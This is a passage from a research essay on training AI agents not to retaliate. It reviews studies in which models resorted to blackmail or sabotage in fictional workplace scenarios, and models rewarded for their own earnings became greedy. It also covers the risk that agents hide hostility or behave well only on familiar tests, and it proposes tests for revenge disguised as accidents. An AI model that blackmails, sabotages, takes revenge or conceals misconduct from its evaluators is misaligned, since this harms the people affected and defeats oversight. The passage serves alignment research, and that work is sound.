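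Examples of good conduct seem to teach more when they include reasons. Anthropic had found that its models sometimes resorted to blackmail or sabotage in fictional workplace scenarios. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted a similar temptation. The misconduct rate across three test scenarios fell only from 22% to 15%.

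The researchers then generated new transcripts with an extra instruction to think carefully about ethics, and deleted the instruction before training. The assistant still resisted the temptation, but tended to explain its decision in terms of its values. Training on these transcripts reduced misconduct to about 3%. The explanations were part of the visible answer because the researchers had turned off the model's separate reasoning mode.

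In another dataset, users described their own ethical dilemmas and the assistant gave them advice, so the assistant itself faced no temptations. Training on this dataset worked as well on the three scenarios as training on a set of temptation transcripts 28 times larger, and it did better in a broader assessment of misconduct. The quality of the advice mattered, since misconduct rose to 19% when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles.

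None of this tested retaliation, but a developer could easily adapt the method. For example, a user might ask whether to wreck the business of a supplier who had cheated them. The example answer would explain that wrecking it wouldn't recover the money, while reporting the supplier to the marketplace could protect other buyers. An agent that learned this reason might apply it to disputes that look nothing like the example.

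Reinforcement learning can also spread good traits. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues devoted 5% of an OpenAI model's training data to conversations in which the model was rewarded for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and caution about risk. It did better than a model given the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 separate tests, and its scores across all 53 were an average of 9.1 percentage points higher. Thirty of the improvements and three declines were statistically significant. When the researchers used only health conversations, the model still improved on 17 tests unrelated to health. Again, none of the seven traits they measured directly was about retaliation.

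### What later training does

Some of these effects survived further training. After Tice and colleagues trained all their models to be helpful assistants, the model trained on text about aligned AIs chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of training on documents about Claude's principles lasted through reinforcement learning. But their environments rewarded harmless behaviour, so this later training encouraged the same kind of behaviour as the documents.

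Jagadeesh and colleagues ran a harder test by training their model to give inaccurate or unsafe medical answers. The model still scored better on alignment tests than the comparison model given the same harmful training. The researchers say more work is needed to isolate the cause.

Dispositions can also change quickly. Wang and colleagues restored good behaviour in a misaligned model with only a few hundred harmless examples. A developer might repair a vengeful agent with as little data, but an agent that learned restraint from a few hundred examples might lose it just as easily.

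The experiments by Piche and colleagues, in which models rewarded for their own earnings became greedy, most closely resemble multi-agent training. Those models started with cooperative tendencies, so the reward worked directly against their original disposition, unlike the later training used by Tice and colleagues or by Kutasov and colleagues. A developer should therefore not expect good examples early in training to withstand a long series of games that reward aggression.

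*Concrete research ideas on AI personas*, a 2026 list by Warncke, Riché and Tan, includes the open question of how much later reinforcement learning weakens a persona. To study this for retaliation, a developer could train one copy of a restrained model on the commodity market, where spite is rewarded, and a control copy on ordinary coding tasks, then repeat the last-deal tests on both at intervals. If both copies became vengeful, the restraint would have been fragile from the start.

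A disposition might outlast the model that first had it. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that the behaviour developers specify for today's models will strongly influence later models, and might not suit them. A penalty reasonable for an agent buying datasets could be reckless for one managing a power grid.

### Submission and concealment

Training against retaliation can go too far. On the persona account, a model trained only on examples of wronged agents doing nothing may learn to act as a timid character and start giving in to threats that no example covered. The examples should therefore include agents that refuse unfair terms, stop dealing with cheats and impose moderate penalties when these will do some good.

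Reasons would help an agent tell these cases apart, but they also make it easier to exploit. An agent that has learned not to punish when punishment can't influence anyone may spare a cheat who falsely claims to be closing down tomorrow. It needs to check such claims, or follow a rule of punishing moderately when it can't.

Suppressing a trait can also have side effects. Berg and Lulla tried weakening the three antisocial patterns in Llama instead of strengthening them. The model's overall score for antisocial behaviour hardly changed, but it endorsed unjustifiable harm in 40% of dilemmas, up from 20%. The result may not generalise, because it comes from only ten such dilemmas and five trials, but it is a reason for developers to test for more than the trait they set out to reduce.

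An agent might also keep its hostility and learn to hide it. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that naive training for good behaviour could make misalignment harder to detect. Kutasov and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem, in which training on scenarios similar to their tests reduced misconduct on those tests but not in a separate set of audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this kind of training, almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't had that training. This shows that training on scenarios like those in a test can make the test a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere, though it doesn't show that the model was hiding anything. A developer should keep some of the last-deal tests entirely out of training.

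Asking the agent whether it is vengeful is no substitute for testing how it behaves. In another part of their experiment, Berg and Lulla strengthened patterns found by searching for words such as "narcissistic". The model then described itself as darker, with its score rising from 2.56 to 2.96 out of 5, but its choices in the behavioural scenarios didn't get worse. An agent could also learn to describe itself as forgiving while continuing to take revenge.

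Tests for hidden hostility should give the agent ways to do harm that look like accidents. The cheated buyer could send the seller's next invoice to the wrong address, leave a security warning unread or process a refund slowly. A careless agent would make such mistakes with every seller, so the test should include honest sellers. If the buyer makes more mistakes with sellers who cheated it, even when nobody could learn from the harm, training has probably changed only how it takes revenge.
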